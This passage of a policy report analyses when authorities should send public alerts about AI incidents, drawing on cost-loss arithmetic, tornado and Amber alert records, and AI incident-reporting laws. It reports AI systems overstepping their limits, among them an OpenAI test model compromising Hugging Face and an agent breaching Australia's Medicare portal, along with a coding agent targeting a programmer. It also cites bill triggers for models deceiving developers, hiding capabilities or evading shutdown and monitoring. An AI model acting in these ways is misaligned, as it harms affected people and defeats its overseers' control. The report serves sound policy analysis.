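The loose criteria miss one real emergency every four years, compared with six under the strict criteria, although the loose criteria look much worse in the last row. If 60 percent of people act on an alert under the strict criteria, and all emergencies are equally serious, the 3.5 true alerts a year are equivalent to fully protecting everyone in 2.1 emergencies (3.5 × 0.6). The loose criteria, with 4.75 true alerts a year, provide the same protection if about 44 percent of people respond (2.1/4.75), and more if the response is higher.

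The loose criteria would produce about 55 alerts a year, almost exactly the number of Amber alerts that Texas issued in 2024. If the number of alerts fully explains the high opt-out rate there, the authority would lose about a quarter of its audience under the loose criteria, and the response would drop from 60 percent to about 44 percent, which is roughly the break-even point. Sending each alert only to a small area would reduce the loss, but people who ignore alerts without turning them off would add to it, so the loose criteria could well do worse than stricter ones.

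### Adding the cost of false alarms

So far the comparison has counted false alarms only for their effect on later responses. To include their direct harm, it helps to look at the reports that pass only the loose criteria. Loosening the criteria adds 1.25 true alerts a year and about 48 false ones, or 38 false alarms for each additional emergency. Only 2.6 percent of these extra alerts are true. The 9 percent figure for all alerts under the loose criteria is misleadingly high because it includes the strong cases that would also pass the strict criteria.

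If people responded equally under both sets of criteria, the loose criteria would be better only if the benefit of catching one more emergency outweighed the harm of 38 false alarms. If people respond less under the loose criteria, each false alarm must do even less harm for those criteria to be better. The table below assumes that the benefit of a true alert and the harm of a false one are both proportional to the number of people who act.

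| Cost of a false alert, as a share of the benefit of a true one | Response at which loose criteria match strict criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 2% | 55% |
| 2.6% | 60% |
| 5% | 90% |
| 10% | None |

At 5 percent, the loose criteria would need a much better response than the strict ones, which is hard to believe when most of their alerts are false. At 10 percent, the harm from the loose criteria's 50 false alarms outweighs the benefit of their 4.75 true alerts. The strict criteria still do well at 10 percent because they produce only two false alarms a year.

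A realistic figure depends on what people are told to do. Avoiding tap water for an hour is a small inconvenience, which might amount to far less than 1 percent of the benefit. Evacuation is a much greater burden, and Paté-Cornell points out that a mass evacuation after a false alert would put people at risk. An authority could therefore reasonably require more certainty before telling people to leave their homes than before telling them to use bottled water.

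The Met Office, Britain's weather service, does something similar by grading its warnings. Roulston and Smith noted that it used a probability threshold of 60 percent for early warnings of severe weather. Since 2011 it has combined likelihood with impact, as its page *How are weather warnings categorised?* explains. A yellow warning can mean that severe effects are possible but uncertain, while a red one means that they are very likely. This lower tier lets forecasters mention an unlikely disaster without asking everyone to change their plans. But yellow can also mean that minor disruption is probable, and *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response* (2023) notes that the public is typically not told explicitly which of these a warning means.

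### The missing numbers for AI incidents

Nobody outside government and the AI companies can yet calculate a base rate for serious AI incidents, even in California, where the law requires developers to report them. Developers submit reports confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The text of the law published by Counsel Stack exempts these reports from public records requests. The office's first annual report to the legislature is due January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Even a full count would include many incidents that developers must report but that would never justify a public alert.

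The right threshold depends heavily on the base rate. Criteria that would be far too loose when real emergencies are rare could be sensible when they are more common. If only 1 of the 1,000 reports in the invented example were real, loosening the criteria would add about 190 false alarms for each additional emergency caught. If 50 were real, it would add fewer than 4.

Detection accuracy is also uncertain. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal for how AI companies should respond to incidents, warned that developers might face more monitoring data than they could handle, and that skilled attackers or the models themselves might evade monitoring. If so, some emergencies would never be reported. The 95 and 70 percent in the worked example count only emergencies reported to the authority, so the real share of misses could be much higher under either set of criteria.

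The loss an alert would prevent is even harder to estimate, because it depends on what the public can do. People can avoid contaminated water, but an alert about an AI agent moving through a bank's internal systems might achieve nothing or start a run on the bank. Anyone estimating L has to start from a particular instruction to the public and work out how much harm would remain if people followed it.

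Better data would narrow these uncertainties, but someone would still have to decide how many disrupted mornings are worth one life. Paté-Cornell concludes that settling the trade-off between false alarms and misses requires a value judgment. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* similarly describes its threshold as dependent on assumed costs, which vary by region. Tornado warnings have decades of records, yet Brooks and Correia, in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, knew of no work that had estimated the costs of false alarms and misses.

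So a precise figure such as "alert above 12 percent" would look like a measurement but would really be a judgment. The calculation is still useful because it turns a vague dispute about caution into a question officials can answer in public: how many false alarms would they accept to catch one more real emergency? If they would accept only 10, the loose criteria in the example are too loose. If they would accept 100, the strict criteria are probably too strict, unless false alarms greatly reduce the response.

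### Improving the evidence before an alert

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed events, and lowering it does the opposite, as US tornado warnings show. In 2011 the National Weather Service warned of about 70 percent of tornadoes before they formed. After that year's disasters, especially the one in Joplin, it faced demands for fewer false alarms and appears to have raised its threshold. The false-alarm ratio fell, but between 2013 and 2016 forecasters gave advance warning of only about half of tornadoes. Brooks and Correia found no change in forecasters' skill at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones. They estimate that, at that level of skill, reducing the false-alarm ratio by one percentage point lowers the detection rate by about two points.

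It is unclear whether that exchange was worthwhile. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* suggests that the Weather Service could not reduce deaths and injuries simply by trading detection for fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

Better evidence can reduce both missed events and false alarms. In 1986 forecasters gave advance warning of only about a quarter of tornadoes. Detection improved greatly over the next two decades while the false-alarm ratio slowly fell. A lower threshold in the late 1990s explains part of the gain in detection, but forecasters' skill also improved in the early 1990s, most likely because of a new radar network.

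For an AI alert, the equivalent of new radar might be a second, independent check. In the invented example, the authority could use the loose criteria to choose which reports to investigate urgently, then call the water plant's engineers or inspect the developer's logs before alerting anyone. Suppose this check confirms 95 percent of the real emergencies and rejects 96 percent of the false reports. The authority would then send about 4.5 true alerts and 2 false ones a year, catching one more real emergency than under the strict criteria with no more false alarms.

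The gain depends on the second check being independent. If the engineers only repeat what the developer told them, their confirmation adds little. Sawada and colleagues also recommend improving accuracy before adjusting the threshold to account for public trust. In their simulations, trust made more difference to the best threshold when forecasts were accurate, so better evidence would not remove the need to choose a threshold.

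Checking also takes time. Blum and Paté-Cornell treat the decision as a repeated choice between alerting now and waiting for another signal, with a minimum lead time for each response. If residents need 20 minutes to hear about unsafe water and stop drinking it, and the water will reach them in two hours, officials can spend up to 100 minutes checking. If it will reach them in 25 minutes, officials have at most five minutes to check, and may have to send the alert on evidence they would otherwise consider too weak.

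## Writing activation criteria for an AI alert and testing them on real incidents

An official with five minutes to check a report has no time to weigh the drawbacks of an alert against the losses it might prevent. Someone has to do that beforehand, so that the activation criteria include only questions a duty officer can answer at night with incomplete facts.

No published proposal appears to set activation criteria for warning the public about AI incidents. Recent laws and bills cover reports to governments, and the most detailed study of triggers covers cooperation between governments. A designer can borrow thresholds from both but would need to raise them, because the public will tolerate far fewer messages than officials can receive.

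The criteria have to cover whether AI is the cause, how severe and how certain the danger is, how soon people must act, whether they can do anything useful, and who those people are.

### Whether AI is the cause

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) makes causation the first criterion in its framework for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Two of its test cases show what an AI alert could exclude if it also required causation. The framework excluded an alleged plot to use ricin, a deadly poison, which Indian authorities disrupted, because nobody had confirmed that AI helped the plotters. It also excluded a school shooting because AI had not caused the attack, although OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's violent conversations beforehand and the company allegedly did not tell the authorities.

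Those results may be right for a body that coordinates responses to AI incidents. But anyone near a poisoner or a gunman needs the same warning whether or not AI was involved, so the causation criterion should never hold up a warning. If a danger meets all the other criteria and its cause is unclear, officials should send the ordinary alert for that danger. Evidence of AI involvement then matters only if it changes what people should do, such as ignoring phone calls from a voice that sounds like the mayor's.

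The level of proof also needs careful wording. The Justice Department recommends an Amber alert when police reasonably believe that an abduction has occurred. But the federal rule on phone alerts, as published by FindLaw, paraphrases this criterion as "confirms a child has been abducted." Police might reach a reasonable belief in ten minutes but not confirm the abduction until the next day. The rule also lists four types of Amber alert, including one for children who vanish in unknown circumstances and one for endangered runaways, neither of which fits the requirement to confirm an abduction. Because the wording is inconsistent, an officer could find a sentence to support almost any decision.

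For an AI alert, reasonable belief is the better standard, because tracing an attack to a particular model could take weeks. Officials shouldn't have to establish intent. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their framework because responders can rarely determine it at the start, and they note that international health rules apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

### A ready-made scale for severity, urgency and certainty

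An AI alert can use the minimum levels for Imminent Threat Alerts as its scale. The table lists these levels with their federal definitions and the Common Alerting Protocol levels that are below the minimum.

| | High enough for a phone alert | Too low |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Extreme (an extraordinary threat to life or property) or severe (a significant threat) | Moderate, minor |
| Urgency | Immediate (people should act now) or expected (they should act within the next hour) | Future, past |
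| Certainty | Observed (it has happened or is happening) or likely (a probability above 50 percent) | Possible, unlikely |

An event has to reach the minimum on all three. These definitions have been stable and were already in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012). An AI alert might not need a new event code. FEMA's *IPAWS Event Code Glossary* (2025) includes a Civil Emergency Message for significant threats to public safety or property that are imminent or in progress, with a terrorist threat as an example.

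People could still disagree about the scale, because "a significant threat" could describe a stolen customer database or a poisoned reservoir. A designer should therefore define what counts, perhaps as a realistic chance that several people will die or need hospital treatment, or that a community will lose an essential service such as emergency calls. The designer should consider the harm people would face without a warning.

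Urgency should likewise depend on how soon people must act. A program might copy itself across a thousand servers in a minute without any resident needing to do anything that day. If the criteria base urgency on the speed of the AI system, nearly every AI incident will look urgent.

The certainty criterion causes the most trouble. Officials may be sure that an AI system has found a software flaw but think it improbable that anyone will use it to hurt people this week. The criterion has to be based on the likelihood of danger to the public. Under the cost-loss rule, the 50 percent minimum is too strict for cheap precautions, but it applies only to phone alerts, so officials could use local radio or a city website as a lower tier when a danger is merely possible.

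### What people can do, and which people

Under the recommended Amber criteria, police need enough descriptive information for an alert to help. An AI alert similarly needs an instruction people can follow. One practical test is to try writing down who should do what, and by when. If the drafter can write only "be vigilant," the event doesn't qualify.

Phone alerts are sent to people in a particular area, but some AI incidents would affect the users of a product, wherever they are. Suppose a fault in a home assistant endangers two million people scattered across the United States. A national phone alert would reach more than 150 people for each person at risk. The company could probably contact its users directly, so a public alert would make sense only if the company couldn't reach them or if they had reason to distrust messages from the product.

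Officials therefore need to be able to name an area or group and reach it without disturbing too many other people. They could do this for a city's water customers, who are easy to identify and live close together, but not for "anyone who might receive a fake message," which covers the entire population.

### What laws and bills treat as a reportable incident

Lawmakers have already had to define serious AI incidents, but none of the five rules below sets criteria for a public broadcast.

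| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it require proven harm? | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, except when a model deceives its developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Probably much as in California | The state |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Law since 2024, taking effect in stages | Yes, with a partial exception for fundamental rights | National market surveillance authorities |
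| FRONTIER Act | House bill, in committee as of September | For one of its four triggers | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | For some triggers | The Homeland Security secretary decides whether to intervene |

California's law gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report "critical safety incidents". According to Gomez and colleagues, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy) counts only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. New York uses the same term but sets a 72-hour deadline, as The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The European rule covers high-risk AI systems and was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone much of the high-risk regime.

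The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require much less proof of harm. A developer would have to report any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of the model
- deception by the model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

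Only harm from a catastrophic risk requires that people were hurt or property was damaged. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The developer would have 72 hours from when it had reasonable grounds to believe an incident had occurred.

*House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*, posted by Representative Ted Lieu's office, says the AI Kill Switch Act's triggers include a model hiding its capabilities or evading shutdown, at least 10 deaths, at least $100 million in economic damage, and loss of control. The Homeland Security secretary would decide when to shut down or slow the model, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill's thresholds for deaths and damage are a fifth and a tenth, respectively,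 of those in the other House bill, which suggests there is little agreement on how severe an incident must be.

Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they pass first. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed that bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. If it passed, the states would lose much of their role. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that the bill would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk, and names the California and New York laws among those the bill targets.

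That would matter for public warnings, because California's reports go to an office that already coordinates disaster response. Under the federal bill, they would go to the Commerce Department, which would have to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, but emergency managers would have no such right. The developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours about an incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That is the bill's most direct route to someone who could warn the public, but it is too slow for a phone alert about a danger people must act on within the hour. The first report of a fast attack will probably have to come from the water plant or hospital under attack.

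These definitions may also be hard to apply. The bill does not define "loss of control." The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which criticizes a proposed federal framework, notes that experts have no agreed method for evaluating loss of control. It compares "critical safety incident" to the language of a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, under which a reportable incident still had no settled definition four years later. If an alert plan copied these phrases, a duty officer would have to settle the same dispute in minutes.

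### A framework tested on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues did something that drafters of incident rules rarely do, which is to write criteria and then run them on documented cases. They started with 27 candidate dimensions from AI regulation, incident databases and other fields such as public health and finance, and reduced them to eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

1. *AI causation.* Was AI a causal factor, and with what confidence?
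2. *Scope.* Do existing rules exclude the incident, for example because it is military?
3. *Immediate escalation.* Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, the incident goes straight to the international level, even without confirmed harm.
4. *Pattern.* Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor treats them as a group.
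5. *Harm.* Does the harm fall into a recognized category, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
6. *Spread.* Does containing it require international coordination?
7. *Irreversibility.* Does permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. *Near miss.* Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The three possible outcomes are "escalate", which means that governments need to coordinate; "alert", which means that they should share information or offer support; and "discard", which means that no international response is necessary. An "alert" here is a message between officials.

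| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualized images of people without consent | Escalate | Severity of the images as a group |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severity of the cases as a group |
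| A coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Wider risk without severe harm |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to report a future school shooter | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-assisted influence campaigns | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
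| A Russian network planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |

The framework worked best on sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was easy to identify, and poorly on harm that builds up from many small events. The team rated both the images and the psychological harm "escalate" on severity, but neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm by the scale's numerical descriptions. Each scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to combine those scores. The final classification therefore seems to rest on the team's judgment that the harm was obviously serious, and a stricter reader of the same criteria might have discarded both cases.

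The test is also better evidence about misses than about false alarms. The team that designed the framework chose the incidents and judged the results, and nearly all ten incidents had attracted wide attention. Nobody ran the criteria on a few hundred trivial malfunctions to see how many would wrongly pass.

### Why rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues trace the misses to four features of current rules. The most important for an alert is that the rules require confirmed harm, when an alert would be useful earlier. A developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon but have no way to find out what happens next. Gomez and colleagues would allow escalation before any harm occurs if severe and irreversible harm is probable without action, there is little time to intervene, and no single organization can see both the risk and its result.

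Rules also tend to assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, the Grok incident produced about 6,700 images an hour. A single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, while millions together might score 4 or 5. Financial firms in the EU already have to combine computer failures with the same root cause before deciding whether to report them. An AI alert could use the same rule for simultaneous attacks, since odd readings at ten water plants on the same evening are more alarming than odd readings at one.

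Some legal thresholds are impractical to test. One part of the EU definition covers breaches of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights." To use that as a trigger, a developer would first have to identify every relevant obligation and decide what a breach would look like in its data. California's figures of 50 casualties or $1 billion are easy to understand but leave out an attack that seriously harms 30 people. The EU's rules for financial firms are more graduated, with several measures such as whether a failure affects more than 10 percent of users or lasts more than 24 hours. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend walking through real incidents to find thresholds that are hard to apply under time pressure, and choosing measurable substitutes in advance.

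Activation rules also assume an event with a beginning and an end, which psychological harm from chatbots lacks. OpenAI's figures suggest that about 500,000 people a week, or 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If the criteria require only that serious harm is happening, they will be met every week and the alert will never end. Requiring a distinct incident would prevent any alert, because no single conversation will qualify.

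Banks have a similar problem with fraud, which never stops, and they respond when losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach for AI. Companies would agree on what to count, measure it continuously, and then set limits on how far it may rise. With a baseline of 500,000, for example, a regulator might investigate if the number exceeded 600,000 for two weeks in a row. No such baseline exists yet, and developers hold most of the data. Even with a good baseline, the right response to a rise in psychological harm would usually be to change the product and advise doctors, not to send an alert to every phone in a city.

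### Events that always require a notice

The list for immediate escalation comes from the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza. Smallpox spreads quickly, so officials who wait for a larger outbreak lose their best chance to contain it. The list also saves time because nobody has to debate whether a case is serious enough to report.

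An equivalent AI list is attractive for the same reasons, but it should trigger a notice to the issuing authority, not a public alert. A doctor who finds smallpox calls the health department, which traces contacts long before it considers alerting the public. Likewise, emergency officials should be told immediately if a model's weights are stolen, even though residents can do nothing about it. The list would let officials start checking sooner, and they would still use the stricter criteria to decide whether to broadcast an alert.

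Such a list works only if someone reports the event. Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting because developers can usually see a hazard first but have the least incentive to report it. Sometimes, though, developers see no sign of the event. Gomez and Machado note that state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and that intelligence services and journalists found them.

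### A sample set of criteria

The five criteria below combine these choices. An issuing authority would send an AI alert only if the evidence available at the time satisfied all five.

1. *AI involvement.* Officials reasonably believe that an AI system is causing or materially worsening the danger.
2. *Severity.* Without a warning, several people could die or need hospital treatment, or a community could lose an essential service.
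3. *Urgency.* People need to act now or within the next hour.
4. *Certainty.* The danger to those people is already present or more likely than not.
5. *Useful action.* Officials can tell people in a named area, or users of a named product, to do something specific that will reduce the harm.

The list comes with two rules. If an event meets every criterion except AI involvement, officials send the ordinary alert for that type of danger. If only the certainty criterion is unmet, they prepare the message, keep checking, and consider a lower-tier notice.

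Four events from 2026 and one invented attack show how the set would work.

| Case | Result | Deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI test model compromises Hugging Face | No alert | Severity |
| OpenAI agent breaches Australian Medicare portal | No alert | Severity |
| AI models find weaknesses in cryptography | No alert | Urgency |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks increase | No general alert | Useful action |
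| Attack on a city's water (invented) | Alert | Certainty |

### Four events from 2026

In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly, and OpenAI published its own account five days later. The incident was alarming and helped prompt action in Congress, but it does not meet the severity criterion because it did not threaten lives or an essential service. It would probably still have been reportable under the FRONTIER Act as a loss of control. California's law would be less likely to cover it, because that law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

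The breach of Australia's Medicare portal by an OpenAI agent in June also fails the severity criterion. The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct effects minor. The government did not hear of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If the agent had taken dangerous control of a medical system, that three-month delay would have made any alert useless. The American bills would not fully solve this problem for Australia, because the developer would report to Washington.

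The cryptography case is harder. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld the methods and the names of the algorithms, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but that the agency also saw no immediate threat.

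The possible harm is enormous, and AI's role is not in doubt. An official applying the certainty criterion to the discovery would mark it "observed" and might feel obliged to send an alert. The urgency criterion prevents that, because nobody outside the organizations that run these systems had to act within the hour, and most people could not have replaced the algorithms. The companies had told the US government first, which is what an always-notify list would require. If criminals began using the weaknesses to empty accounts at a particular bank, officials would have to apply the criteria again, and an alert such as "do not use this bank's app tonight" might meet them.

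The autumn rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks resembles the continuing harms that either keep an alert active permanently or never activate it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked increase since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorized-access breaches in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). That is more than seven times the earlier daily rate. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that such campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

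A general alert would have had no particular area to cover and no specific instruction to give, even though the attacks were real and some were probably severe. The British agency advised that good security practice would stop nearly all the attacks it had seen, which is useful to organizations over a period of weeks. A jump like Japan's would exceed any sensible tolerance and justify an urgent notice to companies and public bodies. A single attack within the wave could still qualify for an alert, for instance if it disabled one city's emergency number and people needed another number to call.

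### An attack on a water supply

Suppose alarms at a treatment plant show a dangerous chemical level at 6 p.m. Faulty sensors have caused similar alarms before, and the engineers put the chance of real contamination at 20 percent. The incident meets the criteria for severity, urgency and useful action, but not for certainty. The issuing authority drafts a message and marks the area the plant serves.

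At 6:10 an engineer tests a sample by hand and finds that the water is unsafe. The water will reach the first homes at 6:50. The danger is now likely enough for an alert, so at 6:12 the authority tells residents not to drink from the tap.

The first message is an ordinary water warning because nobody yet knows who or what changed the chemical dose. At 7:30 investigators find good evidence that an AI agent controls the plant's software and is sending residents realistic texts saying the water is safe. All five criteria are now met, so the authority sends an AI alert telling residents to ignore those texts and trust only the city's phone line. If the causation criterion had also applied to the first message, residents would have been drinking contaminated water for 40 minutes.

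Now suppose the hand test takes until 7:00. If residents need 20 minutes to hear a warning and respond, the last good moment to warn them is 6:30, when the estimate is still 20 percent. The cost-loss rule would favor a warning, but the federal minimum rules out a phone alert. The authority could ask local radio stations to broadcast a precaution, though this would reach fewer people. It should not call a 20 percent chance "likely," even once and for a good reason, because the word will then mean less in the next alert.

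### Testing for missed emergencies

None of the four real events meets the sample criteria, and probably none of the ten that Gomez and colleagues used would either. This is some evidence that the criteria would not produce too many public alerts. It is almost no evidence about whether they would miss an event that needed one, because none of these events clearly called for a public broadcast, so a rule that never allowed an alert would do just as well on this test.

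A designer could look for misses by supposing that an AI system had caused past emergencies unrelated to AI, such as chemical leaks, contaminated water and failures of emergency phone lines. The method Gomez and colleagues used would suit this well. For each incident, they asked whether the framework would have triggered, at which step, and on what evidence available at different times. They then changed one fact at a time to see when the classification changed.

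The results will depend partly on who applies the criteria. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge their cases differently, and they recommend exercises with a wider range of participants. A designer could give the same case file to ten duty officers, working separately, and release the evidence minute by minute. If nine send the water warning at 6:12 and one waits for proof of an AI attack, that officer may need training, but an even split would mean the criteria need rewriting.

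## How police have applied the Amber criteria in practice

On the night of December 19, 2022, a woman stole an idling car outside a pizzeria in Columbus, Ohio, with five-month-old twin boys in the back seat. Caruso, Yancey-Bragg and Looker (2023) reconstruct the police response in *Do Amber Alerts work?*, an analysis for USA Today. Nearly two hours after the theft, a police sergeant called the state highway patrol to request an Amber alert, but worried that the case might not qualify because police had no license plate number, little information about the car and no confirmed suspect. Thirty-five minutes later, another sergeant and the patrol's watch desk decided that it qualified. Technical problems then delayed the alert until 1:38 a.m., nearly four hours after the theft.

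The recommended criteria call for "enough" descriptive information, and police have to decide how much that is. If they gradually accept less or demand more, the threshold changes even if the plan's wording stays the same.

### Pressure from families, and who can refuse

A needless alert slightly annoys many people. If police withhold an alert and the child dies, they have to explain the decision to the family and probably to reporters. The cost-loss rule counts the disruption to the public, but the officer who decides is hardly affected by it and could get much of the blame for a death.

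Dee Anderson, a retired Texas sheriff who helped create the first Amber system, told CBS News Texas that it is easier to say yes to an alert than to have a parent "yelling and screaming" for one. In CBS DFW's *They (Public) Don't Pay Attention To It Like They Used To*, Anderson said the biggest threat to the program is officers who lack the backbone to refuse a family.

Deborah Daniels, the first national Amber coordinator, said the Justice Department strongly urged police not to overuse the alerts but also advised them to "err on the side of caution" and send one if there was a good chance that a child was in danger. She was responding to *False alarms endangering future of Amber Alert system* (Hargrove, 2005), which reported a Scripps Howard News Service investigation of the 2004 alerts.

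A state coordinator who is not facing the family can more easily resist pressure to issue an alert, but some coordinators had little power to refuse requests. A Texas official told Hargrove that local police had to confirm they had investigated and believed an abduction had taken place, but "beyond that, it's their call." Florida, by contrast, issued 22 alerts in 2004 and turned down 24 requests.

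Caruso and colleagues found similar differences in more recent records. State officials approved 61 percent of requests in Ohio, 52 percent in Indiana, 28 percent in Wisconsin and 22 percent in Michigan. These rates are only a rough guide to strictness. Indiana most often rejected requests because someone had already found the child. Michigan's coordinator said that most police departments call to ask whether a case qualifies, which means many "refused" requests may have been closer to questions.

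Police seldom face consequences for a needless alert. KSL's *An Amber Alert, but no actual abduction* describes a case in Salt Lake City in which relatives told police that a mother had taken her two-year-old son without custody. They showed officers a court order that was out of date. Police canceled the alert nearly three hours later, after a case manager saw it and gave them the current agreement. KSL's reporters found a reference to that agreement in public court records within minutes, but the patrol officers on the late shift had no access to the court records database.

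That alert was a false alarm, but it did not clearly violate the criteria, because the officers believed that the mother had no right to the boy and the relatives said they feared for his safety. Utah officials review each alert with the police department that requested it, but the meetings are private. The state can bar a department from the system only for deliberate misuse.

### Alerts for children nobody had abducted

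The Scripps Howard investigation is the best-known evidence that police were ignoring the criteria. It found that at least 46 of the 233 Amber alerts in 2004, or about 20 percent, were for children who were lost or had run away, or resulted from hoaxes or misunderstandings. In South Carolina, police issued a statewide alert for a 12-year-old boy after someone found his backpack on a school playground, although they had no description of a suspect or vehicle. The boy had walked off because he was upset about a detention.

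The 46 cases vary in how well they fit the criteria. The backpack alert failed them on almost any reading, because police had little sign of an abduction and no information about an abductor to give the public. In Florida, a witness reported seeing a teenager forced into the trunk of a car. It turned out to be a prank by friends who had run out of seats, but an officer could reasonably have believed the report. Arkansas police knew that a six-year-old boy was lost in the woods when they issued their alert, but they used a lower tier that the state's plan allowed and that did not interrupt broadcasts.

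Hargrove also counted 23 alerts in which police did not know the child's name and 25 without complete details of the suspect or vehicle, and treated both groups as violations. The alerts without a name fell short of the recommended criteria, which call for police to enter the child's name in the national police database. It is less clear that the other 25 did, because the criteria require enough descriptive information to help, not complete details. Texas officials conceded that some of the year's alerts had not met the state's own standards.

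### The national figures since 2005

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children publishes a yearly analysis of the alerts. The table compares an early edition, the *2006 AMBER-Alert Report*, with the *2023 AMBER Alert Report* (2024). It sorts all alerts, including those for cases that proved to be hoaxes or unfounded, by how the case appeared when the center first recorded it.

| Type of case at first | 2006 | 2023 |
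|---|---|---|
| Family abduction | 113 (43%) | 97 (52%) |
| Nonfamily abduction | 115 (44%) | 79 (43%) |
| Lost, injured or otherwise missing | 31 (12%) | 6 (3%) |
| Endangered runaway | 2 (1%) | 3 (2%) |
| All alerts | 261 | 185 |

The 2023 report's headline figure for family abductions is 59 percent. This figure excludes hoaxes and unfounded cases, which the 2006 figure includes, so comparing the two published percentages gives a rise of 16 points, when the real rise is about 9.

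The next table shows how many alerts police later found to be hoaxes or unfounded. KSL supplies the figures for 2024.

| Year | Alerts | Hoaxes | Unfounded | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 275 | 24 | 29 | 19% |
| 2006 | 261 | 10 | 27 | 14% |
| 2019 | 145 | 17 | 7 | 17% |
| 2020 | 200 | 10 | 12 | 11% |
| 2021 | 254 | 11 | 19 | 12% |
| 2022 | 181 | 6 | 6 | 7% |
| 2023 | 185 | 10 | 20 | 16% |
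| 2024 | 189 | 5 | 27 | 17% |

Neither the number of alerts nor the combined share shows a lasting rise. The share more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, but this only returned it to about its 2019 level. The definitions have also widened. In 2006 an "unfounded" case was one in which the child had never been missing. By 2023 the term covered any alert based on information that proved inaccurate, including cases in which a missing child was not in danger. A wider definition should produce a higher count, so police were probably making no more of these mistakes in 2023 than in 2006.

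These counts are closer to a rate of false alarms than of off-criteria alerts, because the center asks whether a case would have met the criteria if police had known all the facts. The first table is a better guide to off-criteria use. If police issue an alert for a runaway, or for a child whose disappearance they can't explain, they probably lack good grounds to believe the child was abducted. Those two groups made up 13 percent of alerts in 2006 and 5 percent in 2023, which suggests that police now apply the abduction criterion more strictly.

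Police were also lax in the early years about entering the child in the national police database with a "Child Abduction" flag, as the criteria require. Of the 316 children in the 2006 alerts, police had not entered 59, and the center could not establish whether they had entered another 42. Of the 215 they did enter, 75 had only an ordinary missing-person flag. Some of this was probably poor paperwork rather than poor judgment, but a database entry is the easiest of the five criteria to check, and police often failed to meet it. The 2023 report has no comparable count.

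On the available figures, police have not loosened the Amber criteria nationally since 2005. The rate of hoaxes and unfounded alerts has fluctuated without a clear trend, and police have probably applied the abduction criterion more strictly.

### Texas and Michigan

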